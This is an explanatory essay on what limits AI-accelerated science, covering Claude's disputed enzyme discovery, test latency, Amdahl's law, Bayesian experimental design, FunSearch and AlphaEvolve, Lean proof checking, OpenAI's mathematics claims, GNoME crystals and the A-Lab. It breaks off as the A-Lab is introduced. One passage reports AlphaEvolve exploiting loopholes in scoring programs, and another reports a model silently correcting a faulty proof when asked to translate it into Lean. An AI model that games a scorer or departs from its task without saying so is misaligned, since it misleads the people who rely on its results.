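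One of the 20 came from jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the enzyme's gene sits next to a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long, and a gene for a partner protein. The find attracted attention because CRISPR was also first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA, but nobody has yet shown what the new system does. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, and Anthropic claimed only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the partner protein.

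The agents checked part of their idea without a new experiment. They retrieved data from a 2022 study that recorded the RNA in bacteria infected by jumbo phages, and found large amounts of RNA from the repeats. This makes it much less likely that the repeats are meaningless DNA. Researchers can use old data to test a new hypothesis, as long as they didn't get the hypothesis by searching the same data until they found a pattern.

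Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. Carl Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his group had known about the repeats for more than a year. The group had also analysed the same 2022 data. None of this was in a published paper, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude while using it for his work. *The New York Times* reviewed messages and figures that documented his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and Mestre had been discussing the systems for years.

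Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he cannot prove that the company took his work. He now thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. The company's biologists chose the type of enzyme, and Zimmer reports that they gave the agents five examples to start from. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, counts four senior molecular biologists among the paper's six authors.

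### Discovery or recovery

A model *recovers* a result when most of the answer was already in its training data or its instructions. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) illustrates this with a poem. Suppose someone trains a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then gives it the opening line and asks for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross. If the output is very close to Coleridge's poem, this shows only that the model learned that poem in training.

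The enzyme case is less clear. Even if Mestre's drafts were in the training data, a few documents would probably leave a much fainter trace than 134 copies of a poem. Yoon and colleagues offer evidence that Claude did the work itself. In the session record, Claude examines the DNA and notices the repeats, and the researchers found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But this doesn't quite answer Mestre, because a model that had read about such repeats might also be more likely to look for them and consider them important.

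Researchers could repeat the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre shared anything. If that model picked out the same system, his drafts could not be the reason. Failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be less capable. Anthropic could also publish the exact prompts, which Zimmer says it had not described, to show how much direction the scientists gave.

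Protein researchers have a cleaner way to test predictions. In a regular competition called CASP, entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's success in the 2020 round persuaded many biologists that it could predict new structures. The Penadés test was similar in that the final answer was unpublished, but the 2023 paper already contained an important part of it.

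If Claude recovered Mestre's result, the episode is little evidence of how much an AI can discover in existing data. If it found the system independently, it did in 21 hours what had taken skilled people much longer. Both groups still have to find out what the system does. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London quoted by Scripps News, says most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

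A later Anthropic project involved more laboratory work. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a search for vaults, hollow structures of unknown purpose in animal and plant cells. Other scientists had seen similar genes in simpler organisms but could not confirm that the proteins formed vaults. Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and helped to choose 44 genes to test. When researchers put these genes into bacteria, 15 produced soluble proteins that could be purified, and electron microscopy showed that 7 of the 15 formed vault-like structures.

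Mestre complained again, because he had been using Claude to write software that modelled how such proteins assemble. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analysis. His complaint concerns where the idea and the choice of genes came from, but the 7 successes and 37 failures came from making the proteins. Edward Marcotte, an evolutionary biochemist, considered that laboratory confirmation more significant than the list of candidates.

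## What sets the time a test takes

Charging an electric car in ten minutes can wear out its battery early, and how early depends on how the current varies during the charge. Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, looked for the best of 224 charging schedules. Charging and discharging a battery until it wears out takes about 40 days, and their equipment could hold 48 batteries at a time. Trying each schedule on three batteries would have required 672 batteries, tested in 14 batches over about 560 days.

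*Latency* is the time from starting a test to having its result, here 40 days. *Throughput* is the number of tests a laboratory completes per unit of time, here 48 every 40 days, or slightly more than one a day. *Serial depth* is the number of tests that must follow one another because each depends on the last result. In this search the serial depth is one, because each schedule can be tested without knowing the result for any other. The 14 batches run one after another only because the equipment can't hold them all at once. With 14 sets of equipment the search would take 40 days, and adding more sets would not shorten it.

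If a *round* is a batch of tests that run at the same time, then

total testing time = number of successive rounds × time per round

and the time per round is the sum of preparation, waiting, measurement and analysis. More machines reduce the number of rounds when a shortage of equipment is the only reason for having several. Robots can also speed up preparation and measurement. Better reasoning speeds up analysis, and it reduces the number of rounds if fewer, better-chosen tests can give the answer. Neither makes a battery wear out sooner under the same conditions.

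Sometimes, though, a different experiment can answer the same question faster. Many laboratory methods copy DNA by growing it inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes. The salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress*. Growing DNA in a faster organism could shorten many experiments by a day or two.

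Waiting isn't always the largest part of a round either. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory, had the AI model GPT-5 look for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 tested 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months, and cut the cost per gram by 40% from the best published result. Each reaction takes about 20 hours, so if all the reactions in a round ran at once, the six rounds would involve only five days of waiting. Between rounds, the staff fixed solutions that were forming solid particles, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. Better organisation could probably have saved much more time than faster reactions.

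### How long one round takes

The length of a round varies widely between fields. Stephen Malina, a machine-learning engineer at a gene-therapy company, writes in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* that an engineer can start checking the possible causes of a software fault within minutes, while each attempt to find out why a cell culture won't grow takes days. He says a full round of experiments with mice is hard to finish in under two to four weeks.

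| Test | Typical time for one round | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof by computer | Seconds | Computation |
| Software test | Minutes | Running the program |
| Cell culture | Days | Growth; human cells divide about once a day |
| Mouse study | 2 to 4 weeks or more | Treating the animals and waiting for a response |
| Running a battery to failure | About 40 days | Hundreds of charges and discharges |
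| Chip fabrication run | About 3 months | Hundreds of manufacturing steps in a fixed order |
| Trial of a drug to prevent fractures | About 3 years | Waiting for enough people to break a bone |

These differences grow when rounds have to run one after another. Ten rounds of a five-minute software test take less than an hour. Ten rounds with mice take at least five to nine months, and ten fracture trials would take 30 years.

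### Sample size and rare events

A round can also take a long time because it needs many subjects. Suppose researchers compare a blood-pressure drug with a placebo. Let σ be the standard deviation of blood pressure, a measure of how much it varies from person to person, and let δ be the smallest difference between the two group averages that they want to detect. The number of people they need in each group is about

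n = 16σ²/δ²

This gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning that if the true difference is δ, it has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is σ√(2/n). For 80% power, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, with 1.96 needed to reach significance and another 0.84 to reach it 80% of the time. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which people round up to 16.

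If the standard deviation is 10 points and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points, they need 64 people in each of two groups. To detect a difference of 2.5 points they need 256 in each, because halving the difference quadruples the sample. A clinic that recruits eight patients a week would fill the first trial in 16 weeks and the second in 64.

Adding clinics could speed up recruitment. Better reasoning can't change how well the drug works, but it can reduce σ, for example by finding a more precise measurement. In the protein project, GPT-5 flagged that the amount of protein varied widely between repeats of the same recipe, with a standard deviation above 40% of the average. The staff changed some of the solutions and brought the typical figure down to 17%. By the formula, that drop cuts the repeats needed to compare two recipes by more than four-fifths.

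For rare events, the number of events matters more than the number of subjects. If a fault strikes one device in 1,000 each year, an engineer watching 100 devices will see it about once a decade, while one watching 10,000 will see it about ten times a year. For the same reason, companies must test driverless cars over long distances to show that they rarely crash, and some medical trials continue until enough patients have had a heart attack.

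Adding subjects doesn't help in the same way when the event takes a long time to happen. If a seal takes at least five years to start cracking, a million new seals will show no cracks in the first year. Engineers can try heating the seals to age them faster, but then they need evidence that heat causes the same kind of damage as normal aging.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. His formula, as Electric's *Amdahl's Law for AI Agents* (2026) gives it, is

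speedup = 1 / (S + (1 − S)/N)

where S is the share of the work that must run in sequence and N is the number of processors. For a research project, S can be the share of the time that AI does not shorten, and N how many times faster AI makes the rest.

A ten-year project with four years of thinking and six years of testing has an S of 0.6. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 years. If the thinking takes no time at all, the project still takes six years, which is only 1.7 times faster.

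Some writers use this law to argue that AI will do little for science as a whole. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, so making them 100 times faster would save less than 5% of the time. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could deal with perhaps 30% of what slows down aviation, which would make progress about 1.4 times faster. He admits that this estimate is simplistic and that some effects may compound. Part of the remaining 70% is adoption, such as retraining pilots, rather than testing.

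The arithmetic in these examples is correct, but it assumes that better thinking leaves the rest of the project unchanged. If better choices also halve the number of testing rounds in the ten-year project, the testing takes three years instead of six. If thinking takes no time, the whole project then takes three years instead of ten, which is 3.3 times faster. Predicting how much AI will speed up a field therefore requires knowing both how much of their time researchers now spend on experiments and how many of those experiments a better reasoner would have skipped.

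### Choosing better tests

Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, believes that choosing experiments well matters more than running many of them. He says in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than throughput. His company builds AI for scientific reasoning, so he has an interest in this being true, but statisticians have long had methods for getting more out of each experiment.

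In *Bayesian experimental design*, a researcher assigns each hypothesis a probability and calculates how much each possible experiment would reduce the uncertainty on average. This average reduction is the mutual information I(θ;Y) between the unknown fact θ and the experiment's result Y. With four equally likely hypotheses, an experiment that would succeed under two of them and fail under the other two provides one bit of information. One that would succeed under only one provides 0.81 bits, and one that would succeed under all four provides none. After each result, the researcher updates the probabilities and chooses the next experiment. Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes, similarly chose experiments that could distinguish between competing hypotheses, carried them out and revised the probabilities.

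Often the aim is to find the best recipe or design rather than the right explanation. The most widely used method for this in automated laboratories is *Bayesian optimisation*, according to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025). The program estimates how well each candidate will perform, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. In the version that Attia and colleagues used, it picks the candidates with the highest μ + βσ, where β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose charging schedule A has an estimated life of 900 charges with an uncertainty of 20, and schedule B has 850 with an uncertainty of 100. If β is 1, A scores 920 and B scores 950, so the program tests B, which might turn out much better than estimated. The program lowers β in later rounds. With the same estimates and a β of 0.25, A would score 905 and B 875, so the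 program would choose A. Each result also changes the estimates for similar schedules, so the program can reject some without testing them.

Attia and colleagues combined this method with a *proxy*, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Their proxy was a prediction of a battery's life from its first 100 charges, which took four days. They needed four rounds of four days each, or 16 days instead of 560, and never tested 117 of the 224 schedules. The proxy made each round ten times shorter, and running fewer rounds made the search another 3.5 times shorter. When they later ran batteries to failure, those charged on the three schedules the program ranked highest lasted 895 charges on average, compared with 728 for those on schedules based on earlier research.

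The 16 days do not include two necessary sets of tests. The program had learned to predict battery life from existing records of 41 batteries run to failure, and the final check used another 45. Each group would fit into one batch of 48, which takes about 40 days, so a laboratory starting from nothing would need roughly 40 + 16 + 40 = 96 days. That is still almost six times faster than testing everything.

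Other laboratories have reported similar savings. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed comparisons from laboratories where a program chooses the experiments. The programs typically needed a sixth as many experiments to reach the same result, with reductions ranging from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. But most of the comparisons were with choosing experiments at random, which a good scientist doesn't do. In one study of a chemical reaction with ten variables, 50 expert chemists got better yields than the program in the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the program was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. In a simple search for the right temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 attempts and the program needed ten.

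A search that needs fewer experiments can still take longer. Suppose a random search takes 600 experiments and an adaptive one takes 100. A laboratory with room for 600 at once could finish the random search in one round. The adaptive search would use less material, but choosing its experiments one at a time would take 100 rounds. To save time, laboratories often choose experiments in batches, as Attia and colleagues did, even though the program can't use the results from a batch until the whole batch is finished.

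It is also uncertain how well language models choose experiments. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results that such systems received. The systems often chose the same experiments anyway, so they can't have been learning much from the results. Newer models may do better. GPT-5's recipes improved from round to round, but the largest improvements came after staff had upgraded the DNA and cell extract and given GPT-5 internet access and a paper describing the previous best recipe. Smith and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from learning from earlier rounds.

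### When tests must follow one another

Parallel tests can replace successive ones if the researcher can list all the possibilities in advance. Suppose a cell culture won't grow because one of its 16 ingredients is bad. Replacing one ingredient at a time could take 15 rounds of one culture each. Replacing half of the remaining candidates each time takes four rounds. The researcher can also find the bad ingredient in a single round of four cultures by replacing eight ingredients in each, chosen so that every ingredient would produce a different pattern of growth and failure if it were the bad one.

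This design fails if the real cause isn't on the list. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Running more of the planned tests at once won't help if nobody suspects the gasket. Somebody first has to notice an odd result and then design a test to explain it.

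In other cases the list is complete but far too long. A protein made of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single changes, since each position could hold any of 19 others. A laboratory that tests all of them, keeps the best one and repeats this twice more needs about 17,000 tests. Testing every combination of three changes would take about 31 billion tests. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American. At that rate, 31 billion tests would take more than 260 years.

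Protein engineers therefore usually improve a protein in steps. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, a 2026 review, describes an automated laboratory that took three rounds to improve an enzyme used to read DNA. The improved enzyme made 37% fewer errors than a commercial one. Engineers who work in steps can miss changes that help only in combination, and an AI that could predict those combinations would reduce the number of both rounds and tests.

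## Mathematics, software and AI research: tests that run on computers

Some hypotheses can be tested using only a computer, without the long waits involved in experiments on batteries, proteins and cell cultures. A program that can propose an answer and check it within seconds can complete thousands of rounds in a day, so even many rounds in sequence cause little delay. Parts of mathematics and software already work this way. AI research comes fairly close, because its experiments also run on computers.

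### Generating and scoring in a loop

The card game Set contains a small problem of this kind. Each of its 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, with three possible values each. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are either all alike or all different. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and nobody knows the size of the largest collection without a set. In 2023 FunSearch, a program from Google DeepMind, built one with 512 cards, up from the previous record of 496.

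FunSearch combines a language model with an automatic scorer:

1. Researchers write a program that builds a collection one card at a time. It always adds the card with the highest priority that doesn't complete a set. They leave open how to calculate the priorities.
2. The language model receives some of the best priority formulas so far and writes a new one.
3. The computer runs the new formula. If it crashes or takes too long, the computer discards it. Otherwise, its score is the number of cards in the finished collection.
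4. The formula and its score go into a database, and the loop returns to step 2.

The language model can be wrong almost every time, because a bad formula wastes little computing time and the scorer discards it. A computer can also check a record collection of 512 cards in less than a second. For any two cards, exactly one third card completes a set, so the computer goes through all 130,816 pairs and checks whether each pair's third card is in the collection.

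AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, runs a similar loop on whole programs. It typically needs thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions, so each attempt can take hours to score. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 64, and one based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work needs 49. DeBardeleben describes the result as the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. A computer can prove that the method works for all such matrices by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication.

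The scoring program has to be right, though. When Bogdan Georgiev and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, it sometimes exploited loopholes in their scoring programs, such as overly rough approximations.

Records in another such field have been broken quickly. The *degree–diameter problem* is to find the largest number of points a network can have, given a limit on the links from each point and a limit on the steps between any two points. With limits of three links and two steps, the answer is ten. The starting point has at most three neighbours, and each of those leads to at most two new points, so the total is at most 1 + 3 + 6. For most other combinations nobody knows the answer, and a public table lists the largest known network for 126 of them. DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements in 2026 up to 7 October, affecting 80 of the 126 entries. He warns that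 the history of earlier records is incomplete and that the count does not show that AI caused the increase. The quick check can confirm that a network works, but not that a larger one is impossible.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians need a proof to show that something is impossible, or true in infinitely many cases. A *verifier* is a procedure that decides by computation alone whether an answer is correct. The best-known verifier for proofs is probably Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems.

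To express in Lean the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone would state that if a = 2m and b = 2n, there is a whole number k such that a + b = 2k. The proof has to supply k. Lean accepts a proof that gives k = m + n, after checking that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) follows from the rules of arithmetic, and rejects one that gives k = mn. An AI system can therefore try thousands of bad arguments without anyone having to read them.

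Lean lets users leave gaps in a proof with the keyword "sorry" and add their own axioms. Readers have to check that a finished proof relies on neither, and that the code states the intended theorem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone forgot to require that the two numbers be prime, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because every even number is the sum of its two halves.

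A Lean proof also does not show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to translate this proof into Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

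### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI estimates that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the company's repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

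Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had broken an argument in one of them and the other two relied on the same construction. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

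Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, in some of the proofs without Lean versions. An earlier trial supports his caution. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company later said that at least five attempts were probably correct, but experts had found a mistake in one that it had been confident about.

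Experts can't review hundreds of manuscripts quickly. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes that a senior colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

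Part of this backlog may be temporary, because AI models can write the Lean versions too. OpenAI says it will keep adding them. If they all pass Lean's check, reviewers will only have to compare each formal statement with the intended problem, which is usually much less work than following the whole proof.

### Checking the Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a "blowup" is possible. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write a Lean version,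 according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

A computation that needs no laboratory can still be expensive. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate that the Navier–Stokes work would have cost a paying customer about $22 million. But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding its ten solutions at roughly $2,000.

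Outside mathematicians have so far confirmed the Navier–Stokes claim only in part. Those who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but found its 166 pages very hard to follow. However, Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. In one step, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than appear in the result, while the Lean code needs five. The Lean version is weaker, so it can't confirm the paper's claim. The three researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong, and one of them, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

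The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the review. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. The article adds that OpenAI's proof relies on an outside force pushing the fluid, which the prize rules allow, and leaves open whether a blowup can happen without that force. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a blowup without it, but nobody else can fully check their claim until they release a file of numerical data that a key step depends on.

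Comparing a formal statement with the intended problem can be quick. On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. (Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* later said that no outsider had reported checking the statement, apparently overlooking the certificate.)

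A similar check took longer for OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is only half of the prize problem. About two weeks later, five physicists announced that roughly a million lines of Lean matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Much of the difference is probably because the Riemann hypothesis is a short statement about a single function, whereas the Yang–Mills problem first needs a definition of what it means for such a theory to exist.

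Someone also has to check whether a problem is still unsolved. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They had relied on a website whose owner, Thomas Bloom, listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published. The literature search was useful, but Lean couldn't have revealed the mistake, because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

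### From a correct proof to a useful one

Alpöge admits that he does not yet fully understand his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, but that mathematicians had wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. They had hoped for ideas they could use on other problems, and a proof that nobody understands does not yet provide those ideas. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

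How much this slows mathematics depends on what people need from a result. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a valid proof of it would establish those theorems even if nobody understood the proof. Future Lean proofs could also use the result immediately. If AI systems do most of the later work, they may not need a readable version of the proof.

The proofs change physics and engineering less than their fame suggests. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so a blowup would show that the equations fail to describe real fluids in that case. Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match measurements very precisely. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, doubts the new proof will change how physicists work.

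### AI research and scarce computing

AI researchers usually test a new training method by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the two. They don't have to wait for cells or animals to grow, but they do need chips. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips for experiments, and each training run uses 1,000 of them for two days. The laboratory can complete five runs a day, so if AI agents propose 100 changes a day, 95 must wait or go untested. Training smaller models on 10 chips each for two days would allow 500 runs a day, but some changes that improve small models do nothing for large ones. How much the shortage of chips slows AI research as a whole depends on how much better ideas can make up for limited computing.

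Until recently, AI agents struggled even to run the experiments. In *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argued that carrying out tests was the agents' main weakness. In PaperBench, one of the benchmarks they cite, an agent has to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.8% on getting the experiments to run and 0.7% on matching the published results.

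A year later, the engineering was no longer the main obstacle. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Still, the study suggests that working code and completed experiments are not enough for sound research, and in this case people rather than a program judged the results.

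The companies' self-reported figures are more favourable. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday, and that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record high. These measurements are preliminary, and more computing may explain part of the rise in experiments.

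AI agents can do more work without making research progress faster. Anthropic has reported that Claude can make the code for training a model run several times faster, but the company assessed the pace of its AI progress and found no sustained doubling. Faster code lets the same chips complete more experiments, but researchers still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results, and many ideas will fail however quickly the code runs.

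### Software that passes its tests

Programmers check software with a *test suite*, a collection of inputs and the results the program should give. An AI agent can write code, run the suite and fix the errors within minutes. But a test suite covers only situations that somebody thought to include.

In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike regularly sends its software small files that describe which attacks to look for. According to the company's own analysis, published that August, one type of file had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests missed this because the test files had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. Several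 real updates used the same wildcard and worked without trouble. Then an update specified a value for field 21, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing value.

A better test suite would have caught this fault, and AI could help write one. A formal proof could also have shown that the program never reads past the end of a list. But a proof covers only the properties somebody has specified, just as Lean checks only the theorem somebody has typed in. No one can list everything customers will do with a program, or every other program on their computers.

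Many companies therefore release a new version to a small share of users first and watch for problems. CrowdStrike now releases these files this way. Running the program on more computers reveals a rare fault sooner, but a fault that appears only when a company closes its accounts at the end of the month can still take a month to show up.

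## Chemistry, materials and cell biology: tests in the laboratory

Suppose an AI system designs an enzyme of 1,000 amino acids that should break down a plastic. Researchers have to make the enzyme before they can test it, and they start by ordering a gene. Three letters of DNA encode each amino acid, so the gene needs 3,000 letters. McCarty puts the price at ten cents a letter, so the gene costs about $300. The price was $20 a letter in 2000 and fell until around 2020.

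The researchers then make many copies of the DNA, paste it into a ring and put the ring into living bacteria. Each of these steps takes from several hours to a day, and the whole process, called *cloning*, can take up to a week. The bacteria have to grow and make the enzyme. The researchers then have to separate the enzyme from everything else in the cells before they can mix it with some plastic and measure what happens.

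If the plastic stays intact, the design may be wrong, the bacteria may have made the enzyme badly, or something in the dish may have stopped it from working. Sam Rodriques's laboratory took six months to trace one such failure to a leaking gasket. He argues that to find the cause, a robot would have had to pick up the dish and notice an oily residue that shouldn't have been there. McCarty adds that biologists often can't reproduce even common experiments, so he doubts that laboratories will automate much of this work soon.

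With better predictions, researchers would make fewer designs that don't work. Materials science is a good field for checking the accuracy of such predictions, because researchers have already used computers to predict far more crystals than chemists could ever make.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that the AI program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. DeepMind listed about 380,000 of them as stable and called the result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

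"Stable" describes the result of a calculation. A program computes the energy of the crystal and compares it with the lowest energy that the same atoms could have as a mixture of other crystals:

ΔE = E(crystal) − E(best mixture)

If the crystal has an energy of −1.02 electronvolts per atom and the best mixture has −1.00, ΔE is −0.02, and the crystal should not tend to break up into the mixture. Chemists call the energies of the best mixtures the *convex hull*, so a stable crystal lies on or below the hull.

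These calculations usually assume a temperature of absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal, with every element in its own positions. In a hot furnace, similar atoms tend to swap places. If equal numbers of two kinds of atom share the same positions at random, the disorder lowers their free energy by about kT ln 2 per atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This reduction is zero at absolute zero and about 0.076 electronvolts per atom at 1,000 °C. Roughly, the atoms will stay ordered at that temperature only if order lowers their energy by more than this amount.

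Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found this problem throughout GNoME's list. One predicted crystal puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although the two atoms have the same charge and almost the same size. Cheetham and Seshadri consider it virtually certain that the atoms would mix, giving the crystal the structure of a known compound. They also picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for every one.

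Other predictions were impractical for simpler reasons. Cheetham and Seshadri found that about 11% of the stable entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram. Another entry, TbSmF₃₀, has so much fluorine that its crystal contains whole fluorine molecules, unlike any known fluoride. The two chemists found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, possible to make and useful.

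Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by its claims and that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. It also said putting different elements into known structures was part of the design. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) supports this description. It compared 5,000 of GNoME's published crystals with those that experimenters have reported since 1980. Only 3.6% used a combination of elements found in the experimental record, while 76.8% used a familiar ratio of atoms. DeepMind had selected those 5,000, so the full list may be less unusual.

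Both sides can be right about novelty, because GNoME mostly proposes new ingredients for old structures. Other scientists have made hundreds of the predicted crystals, so some predictions are correct, but the success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many attempts failed.

### The A-Lab

A *self-driving laboratory* uses the results of one set of experiments to choose the next and carries them out with robots. King traces the design to Eve, a robot that he and his colleagues built to search for drugs. The A-Lab, at Berkeley in California, applies the idea to inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how it works:

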